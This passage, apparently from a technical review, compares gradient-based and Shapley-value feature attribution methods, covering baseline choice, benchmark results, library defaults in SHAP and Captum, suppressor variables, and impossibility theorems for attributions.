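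Koenen and Wright repeated the comparison on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that records who reoffended within two years. When they ranked the features for each defendant, the methods disagreed, as in the earlier study. They also correlated two methods' attributions across defendants, one feature at a time. By that measure, the methods agreed well, except those that use plain gradients.

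A change of reference is enough to produce this pattern. The lender's model is $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, and the average applicant is $(10, 1)$. For an applicant with 12 years at the current address and 5 missed payments, raw gradient × input gives 36 and −10, so the address ranks first by magnitude. The centered version gives 6 and −8, so the missed payments rank first. But each feature's raw and centered attributions differ by a constant, so they correlate perfectly across applicants.

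The choice of baseline may explain less of the disagreement on COMPAS. Koenen and Wright had z-scored the continuous features, so those features already had a mean of zero. Moving the baseline from zero to the mean could change it only for the categorical features, which they had coded as columns of zeros and ones. The rest of the disagreement must have other sources, such as curvature and interactions in the network, or the inclusion of plain gradients, which are not the same kind of attribution.

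### A simulation with known effects

To test centering directly, Koenen and Wright generated data from an additive formula,

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g(X_1) + \cdots + \beta_{12}\, g(X_{12}) + \text{noise},$$

so that they knew each feature's true effect, $\beta_j g(x_j)$. All 12 features had equal strength. In some runs the features were continuous, with means anywhere between −2 and 2, and the function $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. In others they were categorical, with 4 or 12 levels. For each setting, they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers and repeated the whole procedure 200 times.

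The continuous features entered the network unscaled, z-scored, or divided by their largest absolute value (max-abs scaling), which does not subtract the mean. The categorical features were encoded in four ways. Label encoding numbers the levels, one-hot encoding gives each level its own column, dummy encoding leaves out one of those columns, and binary encoding writes the level's number in binary digits. When a feature had several columns, its attribution was the sum of theirs.

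The score for each method was the correlation between a feature's attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test examples.

| Method | Reference | Match with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | none | poor, and sometimes negative for categorical features |
| Gradient × input | zero | good for linear effects, weaker and less stable for nonlinear ones |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | zero | good after z-scoring, worse with unscaled or max-abs data |
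| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | mean | consistently high |
| Expected gradients, DeepSHAP | background distribution | consistently high |

With z-scoring and the usual encodings, most methods that decompose the prediction agreed. Setting the baseline to the mean restored agreement under the other scalings, as expected if distance from the mean is what matters. Label encoding reduced agreement as max-abs scaling did, because it also makes zero an arbitrary reference.

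Gradient × input weakened on nonlinear effects because the slope at the input does not reflect the size of a bend or jump elsewhere.

The close match between the mean and the full background is largely due to the design. If the networks had learned the additive formula exactly, integrated gradients, expected gradients and SHAP would have differed only by a constant for each feature, which does not affect the correlation.

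The data had no interactions or correlated features, a limitation Koenen and Wright acknowledge. The high correlations are therefore good evidence about additive problems but weak evidence about networks that have learned strong interactions.

The networks also learned some effects better than others, explaining about 92% of the variance in the outcome for linear effects, 75% for piecewise linear effects and 57% to 60% for discontinuous ones. Because the score compares attributions with the data-generating formula, a low correlation may mean that the attribution method correctly described a network that had learned the effect poorly.

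In a second experiment, the features had weak, medium and strong effects, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and the comparison included SHAP values from a method that works for any model. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT matched the true effects well and were consistent with these SHAP values. Methods that average over a background did somewhat better on weak and medium effects. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule did especially well on binary and categorical features, both with one baseline and when averaged over many.

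### Ranking features by importance

In their last experiment, where only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, Koenen and Wright looked at rankings instead of correlations. They checked whether the ten largest attributions for each example belonged to those 10 features. The methods with a single mean reference did clearly worse than those with a background distribution, although the two groups had been nearly indistinguishable before.

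Constant shifts probably account for part of this reversal, because they can alter the ranking without changing the correlations. Koenen and Wright give this as one of two possible reasons, the other being that averaging over many references gives irrelevant features smaller attributions.

Plain gradients, which had failed as attributions, separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear or categorical. A linear model shows why, since its gradient $w_i$ is zero only for a feature the model ignores, whereas the attribution $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is also zero for an important feature whose value equals its mean. Identifying the features a model uses is therefore a different task from measuring their contributions to one prediction, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

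Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, reached a similar result on a much larger problem. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people, and planted 400 artificial variants with known effects. Plain gradients had the best overall score of the four methods tested, based on how well each method found the planted variants, ignored decoys and gave stable results. Every method that needs a baseline used the most common genotype. With a single baseline, expected gradients (which the software calls Gradient SHAP) estimates the same quantity as integrated gradients. The benchmark therefore compares gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but it doesn't compare using the mean as the baseline with using the full distribution.

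Importance scores also varied among ten networks that differed only in how their training examples were shuffled. For a typical variant, the standard deviation was 40% to 50% of the average, whichever attribution method was used. Differences between methods therefore have to be fairly large to matter more than retraining.

### Probes on a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed checked the linear identity on real features and then examined the effect of adding a hidden layer. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, on these features to tell positive film-review sentences from negative ones.

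The first probe was a logistic regression. Its SHAP values differed by at most about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ from both its integrated gradients and its centered gradient × input values. Relative to the attributions, this is about five parts in a million, which is rounding error. The methods ranked the 1,301 features with nonzero weights identically.

This match depended on using the same reference for every method. SHAP used 100 training sentences as its background, and the gradient-based methods used the mean of those sentences as their baseline. About 87% of the feature values were zero. A zero baseline would have given these inactive features an attribution of zero and broken the match.

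The second probe had one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and used 116 of the features. For this probe, Xie and Al-Moubayed used DeepSHAP instead of exact SHAP values.

| Methods compared on the second probe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and centered gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP | 0.62 |
| Centered gradient × input and DeepSHAP | 0.42 |

The 0.62 mainly reflects the difference between using one mean baseline and using 100 separate background sentences, rather than a gap between path integrals and Shapley values. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepSHAP equals expected gradients. The probe meets this condition because the methods explained its logit, and SHAP's DeepExplainer applies the Rescale rule to ReLUs and averages over the background. The two methods therefore did the same calculation from different references.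 Approximating the integral with 50 steps adds only a small error.

Xie and Al-Moubayed attribute the divergence between the methods to the ReLUs, and do not draw this conclusion. The ReLUs are necessary for the divergence, because without them the mean and the background would give the same result. But the figure does not show how close either method is to the probe's exact SHAP values.

### The effect of averaging signed attributions

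The study probably lowered the correlation further by averaging each feature's signed attributions over 2,000 held-out sentences before ranking the features by absolute value. Expected gradients average to zero over their own background, and the held-out sentences came from the same dataset, so these averages should also be close to zero. Their exact values depend partly on which 100 sentences were in the background.

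The size of this effect is easy to work out for the linear probe. Its average attribution for feature $i$ is

$$w_i\,(\bar x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the mean over the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_i$ the mean over the 100. Both estimate the same number. If $\sigma_i$ is the feature's standard deviation, their difference has a typical size of

$$\sigma_i\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{2000}} \approx 0.1\,\sigma_i,$$

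and its sign is a matter of chance. The three methods agree perfectly on this number, but a different sample of background sentences could change both the number and the ranking.

On the second probe, integrated gradients from the mean do not average to zero in the same way, because their total includes the Jensen gap. The 0.62 therefore comes from comparing a ranking with a systematic component to one that may be mostly sampling error. Hentschel's experiment on handwritten digits supports this reading, because averaging absolute attributions there gave almost the same ranking from the two references. The networks and data differ, so part of the contrast may have other causes. Comparing the two methods sentence by sentence would settle the question.

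### Do attributions predict interventions?

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether the attributions predict the effect of changing a feature inside GPT-2 Small. They increased one feature's activation at a time, in proportion to its usual level, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They then correlated the attributions of the 116 features with these shifts, once using only their sizes and once including their signs.

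| Probe | Score for each feature | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients or centered gradient × input | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| One hidden layer | DeepSHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| One hidden layer | integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| One hidden layer | centered gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

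The attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they correlated with the size of the measured effects at less than 0.3 and did not predict the direction of those effects. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for testing causes directly.

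The conclusion is sound. For the linear probe it follows from the algebra, because three methods that must return the same number provide only one piece of evidence. The low correlations are harder to interpret. Approximation error cannot explain those on the linear probe, where the SHAP values were exact.

One likely reason is that the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2. The probe may rely on a feature that GPT-2 does not use when it chooses between the two words, in which case a correct explanation of the probe gives a wrong prediction about GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to learn which features matter to the language model.

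The type of intervention matters too. Increasing a feature's activation by a fixed amount measures the slope, which for a linear probe is the weight $w_i$. An averaged attribution multiplies that weight by a difference whose sign is largely accidental. This may be why the plain weights predicted direction much better than SHAP did, with a correlation of 0.41.

A further test supports this explanation. For 100 sentences, the researchers set features to zero one at a time and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP values and with the averages over all sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the signed correlation with the effects on the linear probe was 0.14 for the sentence's own values and −0.31 for the averages. On the second probe, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.44. Averaging therefore discarded information about the direction of the effects, although even the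 individual values predicted it only weakly. On the second probe, the averages predicted the size of the effects better than the individual values did (0.37 against 0.08).

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of a change in sentiment. In one set they added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, and in the other they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether changed features got larger attributions than unchanged ones. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time after an insertion and 52% of the time after a deletion. Guessing would give 50%.

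Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason follows from the centered formula. Most features are usually inactive, so their means are close to zero. A feature that a deletion switches off is therefore close to its mean and gets almost no attribution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because attributions averaged over all sentences showed the same asymmetry.

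### Linear data and nonlinear networks

A benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) shows that the methods can disagree even when the relationship in the data is linear. The benchmark has three artificial classification tasks with 20 features, most of them irrelevant. In the first, the class depends on linear scores, and the true attributions are the absolute values of $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. In the other two, Katakam estimated the true attributions by multiplying each feature by the slope of the true score.

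The networks had four hidden layers. All features had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and integrated gradients used the mean as its baseline. DeepSHAP used 200 background examples. The table shows the average rank correlation with the true attributions.

| Task | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Nonlinear | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
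| Interactions | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The three methods differed more on the first task than on the interaction task. If the network had learned linear scores, they would have agreed on the first task, apart from small sampling differences. But the labels included random noise, and a network with four hidden layers can learn nonlinear scores by fitting that noise. DeepSHAP gave the 15 irrelevant features 16% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for integrated gradients and 30% for gradient × input.

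These scores measure agreement with the true attributions, which describe the rule that generated the data, and not how accurately each method estimates the network's SHAP values. If a network has come to rely on an irrelevant feature, an accurate attribution should assign that feature some credit. Class labels also do not fully determine the network's class scores, because adding the same function to all three scores changes no prediction. Even a perfect classifier could therefore have weights that differ from the true ones. AGOP-IxG, a filtered version of gradient × input that Katakam proposes in the same paper, had the best rank correlations on all three tasks.

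The methods were much harder to tell apart on two real datasets, one about income and one about credit-card defaults. Katakam averaged each method's attributions into one feature ranking, replaced the top features with their means and retrained the network. A score for how quickly accuracy fell as more features were replaced ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 across five methods on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. As in Hentschel's experiments, differences visible in individual explanations did not show up in rankings over a whole dataset.

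### Exact SHAP values as a standard

The most direct test would compare gradient-based attributions with a network's exact SHAP values. Schut and colleagues ran a similar test on Fashion MNIST, using Shapley values estimated from random pixel orders instead of exact ones. Integrated gradients matched these estimates less well than a map of zeros did.

The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues does not need sampling for smaller inputs. They used it to test the accuracy of several estimators of SHAP values, with the mean input as the only reference. These estimators evaluate the network on a sample of the coalitions and infer the SHAP values from the results. LeverageSHAP, which chooses its sample more carefully, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR, which also fits decision trees, did well on some datasets and badly on others. Earlier tests on tree models had not made this weakness obvious.

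Exact values sometimes took less time to compute than repeated estimates. A single run of an estimator is fast but gives no indication of its error, so Boetius and colleagues ran each estimator 100 times. With the largest samples that fitted in memory, the 100 runs of KernelSHAP took 346 seconds on a mushroom dataset with 22 features, while the exact calculation took 25 seconds. On a car dataset with 25 features, KernelSHAP took 351 seconds and the exact calculation took 316. On a credit dataset with 23 features, the exact calculation was slightly slower.

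Boetius and colleagues computed SHAP values that are the right standard for evaluating integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and gradient × input, though they did not evaluate these methods themselves. With the mean as the shared reference, any difference between these SHAP values and integrated gradients would come from how features interact.

Checking whether an attribution equals the SHAP value does not always require the exact SHAP value, because an attribution outside the algorithm's guaranteed bounds on that value cannot equal it. For a network with tanh units on the mushroom data, computing bounds within 1% of the network's output took 37 seconds, while the exact values took 670 seconds.

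The algorithm's first bounds coincide for a linear model, so a wide gap between them is a rough sign that the network is far from linear on the mixtures of input and reference. The sign is only rough because the bounding method itself also widens the gap somewhat. Across the tabular datasets, the width of this gap correlated at 0.96, on logarithmic scales, with the number of pieces the algorithm had to divide the problem into.

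## Choosing an attribution method

The choice of reference comes before the choice of algorithm, because attributions with different references measure different things and more computation cannot make them agree. The model's structure then determines which methods give exact SHAP values for the chosen reference.

### Choosing the comparison

Zero is a natural reference when it means absence, as for the blank background of a handwritten digit or a word that does not occur in a review. For an age or a temperature it is arbitrary. The mean suits features that vary around a typical value, but the mean of a yes-or-no column is a fraction that no real input has. A background distribution consists of real inputs, and it explains why a prediction is above or below average. (Prediction-neutral references, which Hentschel proposes, keep only the inputs whose own prediction is close to that average.)

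A narrower group can be the right background, and it can reverse the sign of an attribution. Under the lender's model, $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, an applicant with 12 years at the current address and 5 missed payments scores 31. Compared with the average applicant, $(10, 1)$, the years at the address add 6 and the missed payments subtract 8. If approved applicants average 14 years and 0.5 missed payments, then compared with them, the years at the address subtract 6 and the missed payments subtract 9. An applicant who asks why they were rejected probably wants the comparison with approved applicants.

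For a classifier, the user also has to choose whether to attribute the logit or the probability. The logit is usually better because more of the equalities hold for it.

### Matching the method to the model

In the table, the target is interventional SHAP values over a background distribution. Expected gradients counts as exact where it converges to those values with enough random draws.

| Model | Exact | Approximate |
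|---|---|---|
| Linear | every centered method | none needed |
| Additive | expected gradients; DeepSHAP if each feature has its own subnetwork | integrated gradients from the mean (off by a constant for each feature); centered gradient × input |
| Additive plus multilinear, including quadratic | expected gradients | integrated gradients from the mean; DeepSHAP; centered gradient × input |
| One hidden layer, linear output | none in general | expected gradients and DeepSHAP, which are equal; methods that use the mean |
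| Deep ReLU network | none, unless all mixtures of the input with each background row share its activation region | expected gradients and DeepSHAP, which can differ; methods that use the mean |
| Gated or attention-based | none in general | expected gradients; DeepSHAP, if the software has rules for products and softmaxes |

For a linear model, centered gradient × input is enough. For an additive model with a separate subnetwork for each feature, gradients are unnecessary because each feature's SHAP value is its subnetwork's output minus that subnetwork's average output over the background data.

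For a network with one hidden layer, DeepSHAP is preferable to expected gradients because it gives the same answer without random draws. In deeper networks, neither method is always closer to SHAP. DeepSHAP is a reasonable choice for a plain ReLU network. Expected gradients is safer for a network with unusual operations because it needs only correct gradients, not a special rule for each operation.

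The mean input may be good enough for ranking features over a whole dataset, as it was in Hentschel's experiments, but it is riskier for individual explanations.

### What each method costs

Suppose the model has 100 features, the background has 100 rows and integrated gradients uses 50 steps. The table shows how many inputs each method sends through the network to explain one prediction.

| Method | Inputs through the network | Backward pass |
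|---|---|---|
| Centered gradient × input | 1 | yes |
| DeepLIFT from the mean | 2 | yes |
| Integrated gradients from the mean | 50 | yes |
| DeepSHAP | 200 (100 pairs of input and background row) | yes |
| Expected gradients, 200 random draws | 200 | yes |
| Integrated gradients from every background row | 5,000 | yes |
| Sampled Shapley values, one random order per row | about 10,000 | no |
| KernelSHAP, 2,248 coalitions | 224,800 | no |
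| Exact Shapley values from the mean | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | no |
| Exact interventional SHAP values | about $1.3 \times 10^{32}$ | no |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so each gradient, which needs both, takes about as long as three predictions. The KernelSHAP row uses the default setting in the explanation library TrustyAI, which is 2,048 sampled coalitions plus two per feature, and assumes that each coalition is evaluated with all 100 background rows.

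The last row is computationally infeasible, since it would take about 4 quadrillion years at a billion evaluations per second. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists a larger number for exact Shapley values, the number of features times its factorial, which is about $10^{160}$ here. That count treats every order of the features separately, although many orders pass through the same coalitions. The matrix also lists the compute for DeepSHAP as steps times inputs, but DeepSHAP has no steps, and Captum's code runs every pair of input and baseline.

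*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* notes that computing exact SHAP values takes polynomial time for decision trees but is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. Boetius and colleagues' exact algorithm improves on enumeration only when the network's outputs have enough structure to exploit.

Grouping the features often makes exact computation practical. Dividing the 100 features into 10 groups gives 1,024 coalitions, which require 102,400 evaluations with 100 background rows. The result is exact for the groups, each treated as one player, but it does not divide the credit within a group.

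### Attribution patching

Interpretability researchers use the same arithmetic on hidden units. To find the units behind a behaviour, they replace one unit's activation with its mean over a dataset and measure how the output changes. Each unit needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates the changes for all units from one backward pass. For a unit with activation $h_k$ and mean activation $\bar h_k$, the estimate is

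$$(\bar h_k - h_k)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}.$$

The gradient estimate of how mean-ablating a unit changes the output is centered gradient × input with the sign reversed, because ablation removes the unit's contribution. The earlier results apply if the layer's activations are treated as the input and the rest of the network as the model. The estimate is exact if the rest of the network is linear. Otherwise, curvature distorts it as it distorts centered gradient × input. Integrating the gradient between the unit's original and mean activations gives the exact change, but requires computing more gradients.

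The mean activation differs from the activation at the mean input because each nonlinear unit can have its own Jensen gap. Patching with mean activations and centering the input features are therefore different comparisons, and their attributions sum to different totals.

### What the libraries compute by default

Two widely used Python libraries, SHAP and Captum, implement most of these methods under their own names.

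| Function | Method | Reference | Default amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP DeepExplainer | DeepSHAP | background rows from the user | every row |
| SHAP GradientExplainer | expected gradients | background rows from the user | 200 draws |
| Captum DeepLift | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | zero | one baseline |
| Captum DeepLiftShap | DeepSHAP | at least two rows from the user | every row |
| Captum IntegratedGradients | integrated gradients | zero | 50 steps |
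| Captum GradientShap | expected gradients | baselines from the user | 5 draws |

Captum's DeepLift and IntegratedGradients use a zero baseline by default, which is easy to miss. Unless the data are already centered, this default gives neither SHAP values nor mean-centered attributions. Getting the mean-centered attributions requires passing the mean input as the baseline.

Expected gradients with 5 draws is very noisy. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 1$, with background values of −1 and 1. The exact answer is 0.5, but each draw gives 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The standard error is 0.39 with 5 draws and 0.06 with 200, and about 24% of runs with 5 draws return exactly 0. The description of GradientShap mentions added noise, but Captum adds none by default.

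SHAP's documentation recommends 100 background rows for a good estimate with DeepExplainer and 1,000 for a very good one. Computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, while the error falls with its square root, so using ten times as many rows makes the estimate about three times as precise. The library may also use fewer rows than the user supplied. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a log message, added in version 0.52.0 in May 2026, that appears when the library sub-samples the background.

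Method descriptions can also mislead. The DeepExplainer page mentions conditional expectations, but DeepExplainer fills in absent features from background rows regardless of the values of the present features, so it targets interventional SHAP values. Captum's *Attribution Algorithms* lists independent features and a linear explanation model as the conditions under which GradientShap approximates SHAP values. Neither condition is necessary for interventional SHAP, though independence matters for conditional SHAP.

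For gated and attention-based networks, implementation details matter. DeepExplainer applies Shapley equations to products, divisions, maxima and softmaxes, according to SHAP's package page. Captum's current DeepLift code does much the same, splitting the joint effect of a product equally between the two factors, whether they are numbers or matrices.

Operations outside Captum's list keep their ordinary gradients, which can break completeness. The list omits SiLU, a common activation function in gated layers, and PyTorch's fused attention function, which computes a whole attention step in one call. Captum also stops with an error if a network uses the same activation module twice.

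A paper that reports attributions should name the reference, the output it explains and the software version. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this, arguing that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Checking the attributions

The quickest check is to compare the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(X)$, with the average prediction computed on the background rows used for the attributions. DeepExplainer runs this check by default, but GradientExplainer does not offer it. Captum's functions return the discrepancy on request. For methods with a single baseline $b$, the attributions should sum to $f(x) - f(b)$.

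When DeepSHAP attributions sum to the wrong total, the cause is usually an operation that DeepSHAP has no rule for, a mismatch between logits and probabilities, or a network still in training mode, where dropout switches units off at random. With expected gradients, the cause may just be too few draws, and with integrated gradients, too few steps.

Attributions can add up to the correct total and still be wrong, because the sum stays the same however the credit is divided among features. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule guarantees a correct total in any deep ReLU network, including the earlier two-layer example, where its attributions differed from the Shapley values. Checking the sum can therefore reveal programming errors and insufficient sampling, but not the error that the Rescale rule itself introduces.

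The Jensen gap helps test whether the mean input can replace the background. It is the difference between the model's average prediction over the background rows and its prediction at the mean of those same rows. Because both use the same rows, the gap is exactly zero for a linear model, and any nonzero gap comes from curvature or interactions. A large gap rules out using the mean. Errors in different features may cancel, so even when the gap is small, it is worth comparing integrated gradients from the mean with expected gradients, feature by feature, on a few inputs.

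Only Shapley values can test the shares directly, and random sampling makes them affordable for a few inputs:

1. Draw a background row and a random order of the features.
2. Starting from the background row, change the features to the input's values one at a time, in that order.
3. Record how much the output changes at each step, and credit the change to the feature that moved.
4. Repeat with new draws, then compute each feature's average and standard error.

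SHAP's SamplingExplainer estimates Shapley values by sampling and suits large background datasets. With 100 features, 1,000 draws require about 100,000 predictions per input, which is feasible for ten or twenty inputs but slow for a whole dataset.

In the hiring example, the exact SHAP value of "male" is 0.05, but a single draw gives either 0 or 1. The standard error is 0.022 after 100 draws, nearly half the value, and 0.007 after 1,000. The attributions from every single draw sum exactly to the difference between the predictions for the input and the background row, so even very poor estimates of the individual attributions can have the correct sum.

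If a gradient-based attribution differs from the sampled SHAP value by several standard errors, the gradient method approximates SHAP poorly for that input. With 100 features, about five will differ by more than two standard errors by chance alone. If the differences are larger or more frequent than that, the sampled values are the better explanation, though the user can instead compute exact values for groups of features.

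### Suppressor variables

Attributions that pass all these checks can still mislead, because methods that return the same numbers share the same faults. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) studies a fault that appears even in linear models.

A suppressor variable has no statistical relationship with the outcome but helps a model predict it by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a blood marker is the sum of a disease signal $s$ and a personal baseline level $r$, which has nothing to do with the disease. The features are $x_1 = s + r$ and $x_2 = r$, where $s$ and $r$ are independent and have mean zero. The best model is

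$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s,$$

which recovers the signal perfectly.

For a patient with $s = 1$ and $r = 2$, the features are $(3, 2)$. Every centered method attributes 3 to the marker and −2 to the baseline level. The baseline level carries no information about the disease on its own, but a doctor might conclude from the negative attribution that a high level protects against it. In Wilming and colleagues' version of the example, the marker's normal level depends on the patient's sex, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

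"Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables" proposes that an explanation should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically related to the outcome. The study applied attribution methods to linear classifiers trained on generated images of two classes. The images combined a known signal pattern, a distractor pattern and noise, so the attributions could be compared with the pixels that truly differed between the classes. Most methods, including SHAP and LRP, could not tell these pixels from suppressors, which are pixels that help the classifier cancel out the distractor but are not themselves related to the class.

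SHAP's nonzero attribution to $x_2$ is reasonable as a description of the model. Setting $x_2$ to its mean of 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, so the model does use the feature, and an attribution of zero would hide that. But it would be a mistake to read the attribution as a fact about the disease. For that purpose, Wilming and colleagues suggest the covariance of each feature with the model's output. If $s$ and $r$ both have a variance of 1, the covariance is 1 for the marker and 0 for the baseline level. Unlike an attribution, this measure describes the model as a whole and not one patient's prediction.

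### Interventional or conditional SHAP

Researchers disagree about whether SHAP should describe the model or the data, a choice reflected in the title of Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" They dispute whether the values substituted for absent features should have to be consistent with the values of the present ones.

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP on causal grounds. A model computes its prediction from its inputs alone, so one can change a single input and hold the others fixed, even if the quantities they represent are related in the world. Interventional SHAP also assigns zero attribution to features the model does not use, whereas conditional SHAP may assign them a nonzero value.

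Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic mixtures of input and background, where training did not constrain the model's output. It can also credit features the model ignores, which can be useful. For example, if a lender's model leaves out gender but uses a feature strongly correlated with it, an auditor who includes gender in the analysis can find the link with conditional SHAP, whereas interventional SHAP gives gender zero.

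Sarpong and Commey note that conditional SHAP requires estimating conditional expectations in many dimensions from limited data. Errors in those estimates become errors in the explanation. The gradient methods can't replace this estimation, because they don't use the probability of one feature given another.

Conditional SHAP does not solve the suppressor problem either. Suppose $s$ and $r$ in the marker example are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Given only $x_1 = 3$, the expected output is 1.5, because the signal and the baseline level are equally likely sources of the high reading. The expected output is 0 given only $x_2$, and 1 given both. The marker adds 1.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 1.25. The baseline level gets −0.25, which is much closer to zero than −2 but still makes the baseline level look associated with the disease.

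*The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* identifies another problem that switching to conditional SHAP does not fix. Suppose two correlated features play symmetric roles in the data. If one receives more credit in a trained model, swapping their roles gives a model that fits equally well but ranks them in the opposite order. Training may produce either model, so the ranking is weak evidence about the data. In simulations with equal true coefficients, the ranking flipped about half the time at every level of correlation.

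If the coefficients differ, conditional SHAP can in principle separate the two features. But when the coefficients differed by only 0.10, the flip rates were still 0.48 for marginal SHAP and 0.34 for the SHAP library's interventional mode. According to the paper, this mode does not exactly implement conditional SHAP, so the paper's claim about conditional values is supported more by the theorem than by these simulations.

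Interventional SHAP is the better default for debugging a model or explaining its decision about a person, because it credits only features the model uses. Conditional SHAP suits questions about the information the features jointly provide, if there is enough data to estimate it. A user who mainly wants to know whether a feature is related to the outcome can test that relationship directly, without either method.

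### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected applicant may want to know whether raising a feature would help (a problem called recourse), and a hospital may want to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from complete methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can be useless for such questions.

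The theorem covers methods that are complete and, in an additive model, give each feature the attribution it would get on its own. It assumes that the background includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as is true of neural networks. Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing when deciding between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls with the feature.

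The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour near the input and the same attribution. One feature is enough to show how this works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare

$$f_A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad f_B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5).$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But near the input, the output of $f_A$ rises with the feature and the output of $f_B$ falls. The attribution depends on how the model behaves all the way from the baseline to the input, so behaviour far from the input can offset any local behaviour. The gradients at the input, 1 and −1, distinguish the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature, while complete methods may not.

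The theorem limits what a user can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP, both of which satisfy its requirements. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

One reply is that worst cases may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues address it with a very simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, they show that the attribution has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a small increase in 25% to 50% of cases, if the average of $X^n$ over the background is between ½ and 1. (The bound holds for a feature with mean zero but not for every mean. With $n = 2$, a mean of 0.8 and an average square of 0.75, the sign is wrong in only about 10% of cases.)

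They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and tested how well attribution methods supported recourse and detected irrelevant features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method did much better than chance.

The recourse experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the direction of a feature's effect was inferred from its attribution alone. In a linear model, the attribution is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which has the same sign as the weight only when the feature is above its mean. For a feature that is symmetric around its mean, this test is right half the time, even though every method is exact. For example, the lender's applicant with no missed payments has an attribution of +2 for that feature, yet more missed payments would lower the score. Dividing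 the attribution by the feature's deviation from the mean recovers the weight, −2, and solves the recourse problem. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their theorem.

A better defence of SHAP is that it divides the difference from a reference and was never a measure of local effects. The investor's attributions similarly divided the existing capital without showing where to put the next dollar. This defence does not justify the way people use SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Even in a linear model, that inference fails for any feature that equals its mean. The causal tests on sparse-autoencoder features are further evidence against reading attributions as effects, because attributions did not predict the direction of interventions.

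To find out how a model's output responds when a feature changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model. In their experiments, they computed the true answer for each feature from 20 copies of the input, with that feature set to evenly spaced values within 10% of its range on either side of its original value. For 100 features this takes 2,000 predictions, fewer than a sampled Shapley estimate needs. Like interventional SHAP, this method holds the other features fixed, so it predicts how the model's output would respond, not what would happen to a person whose other circumstances also changed.
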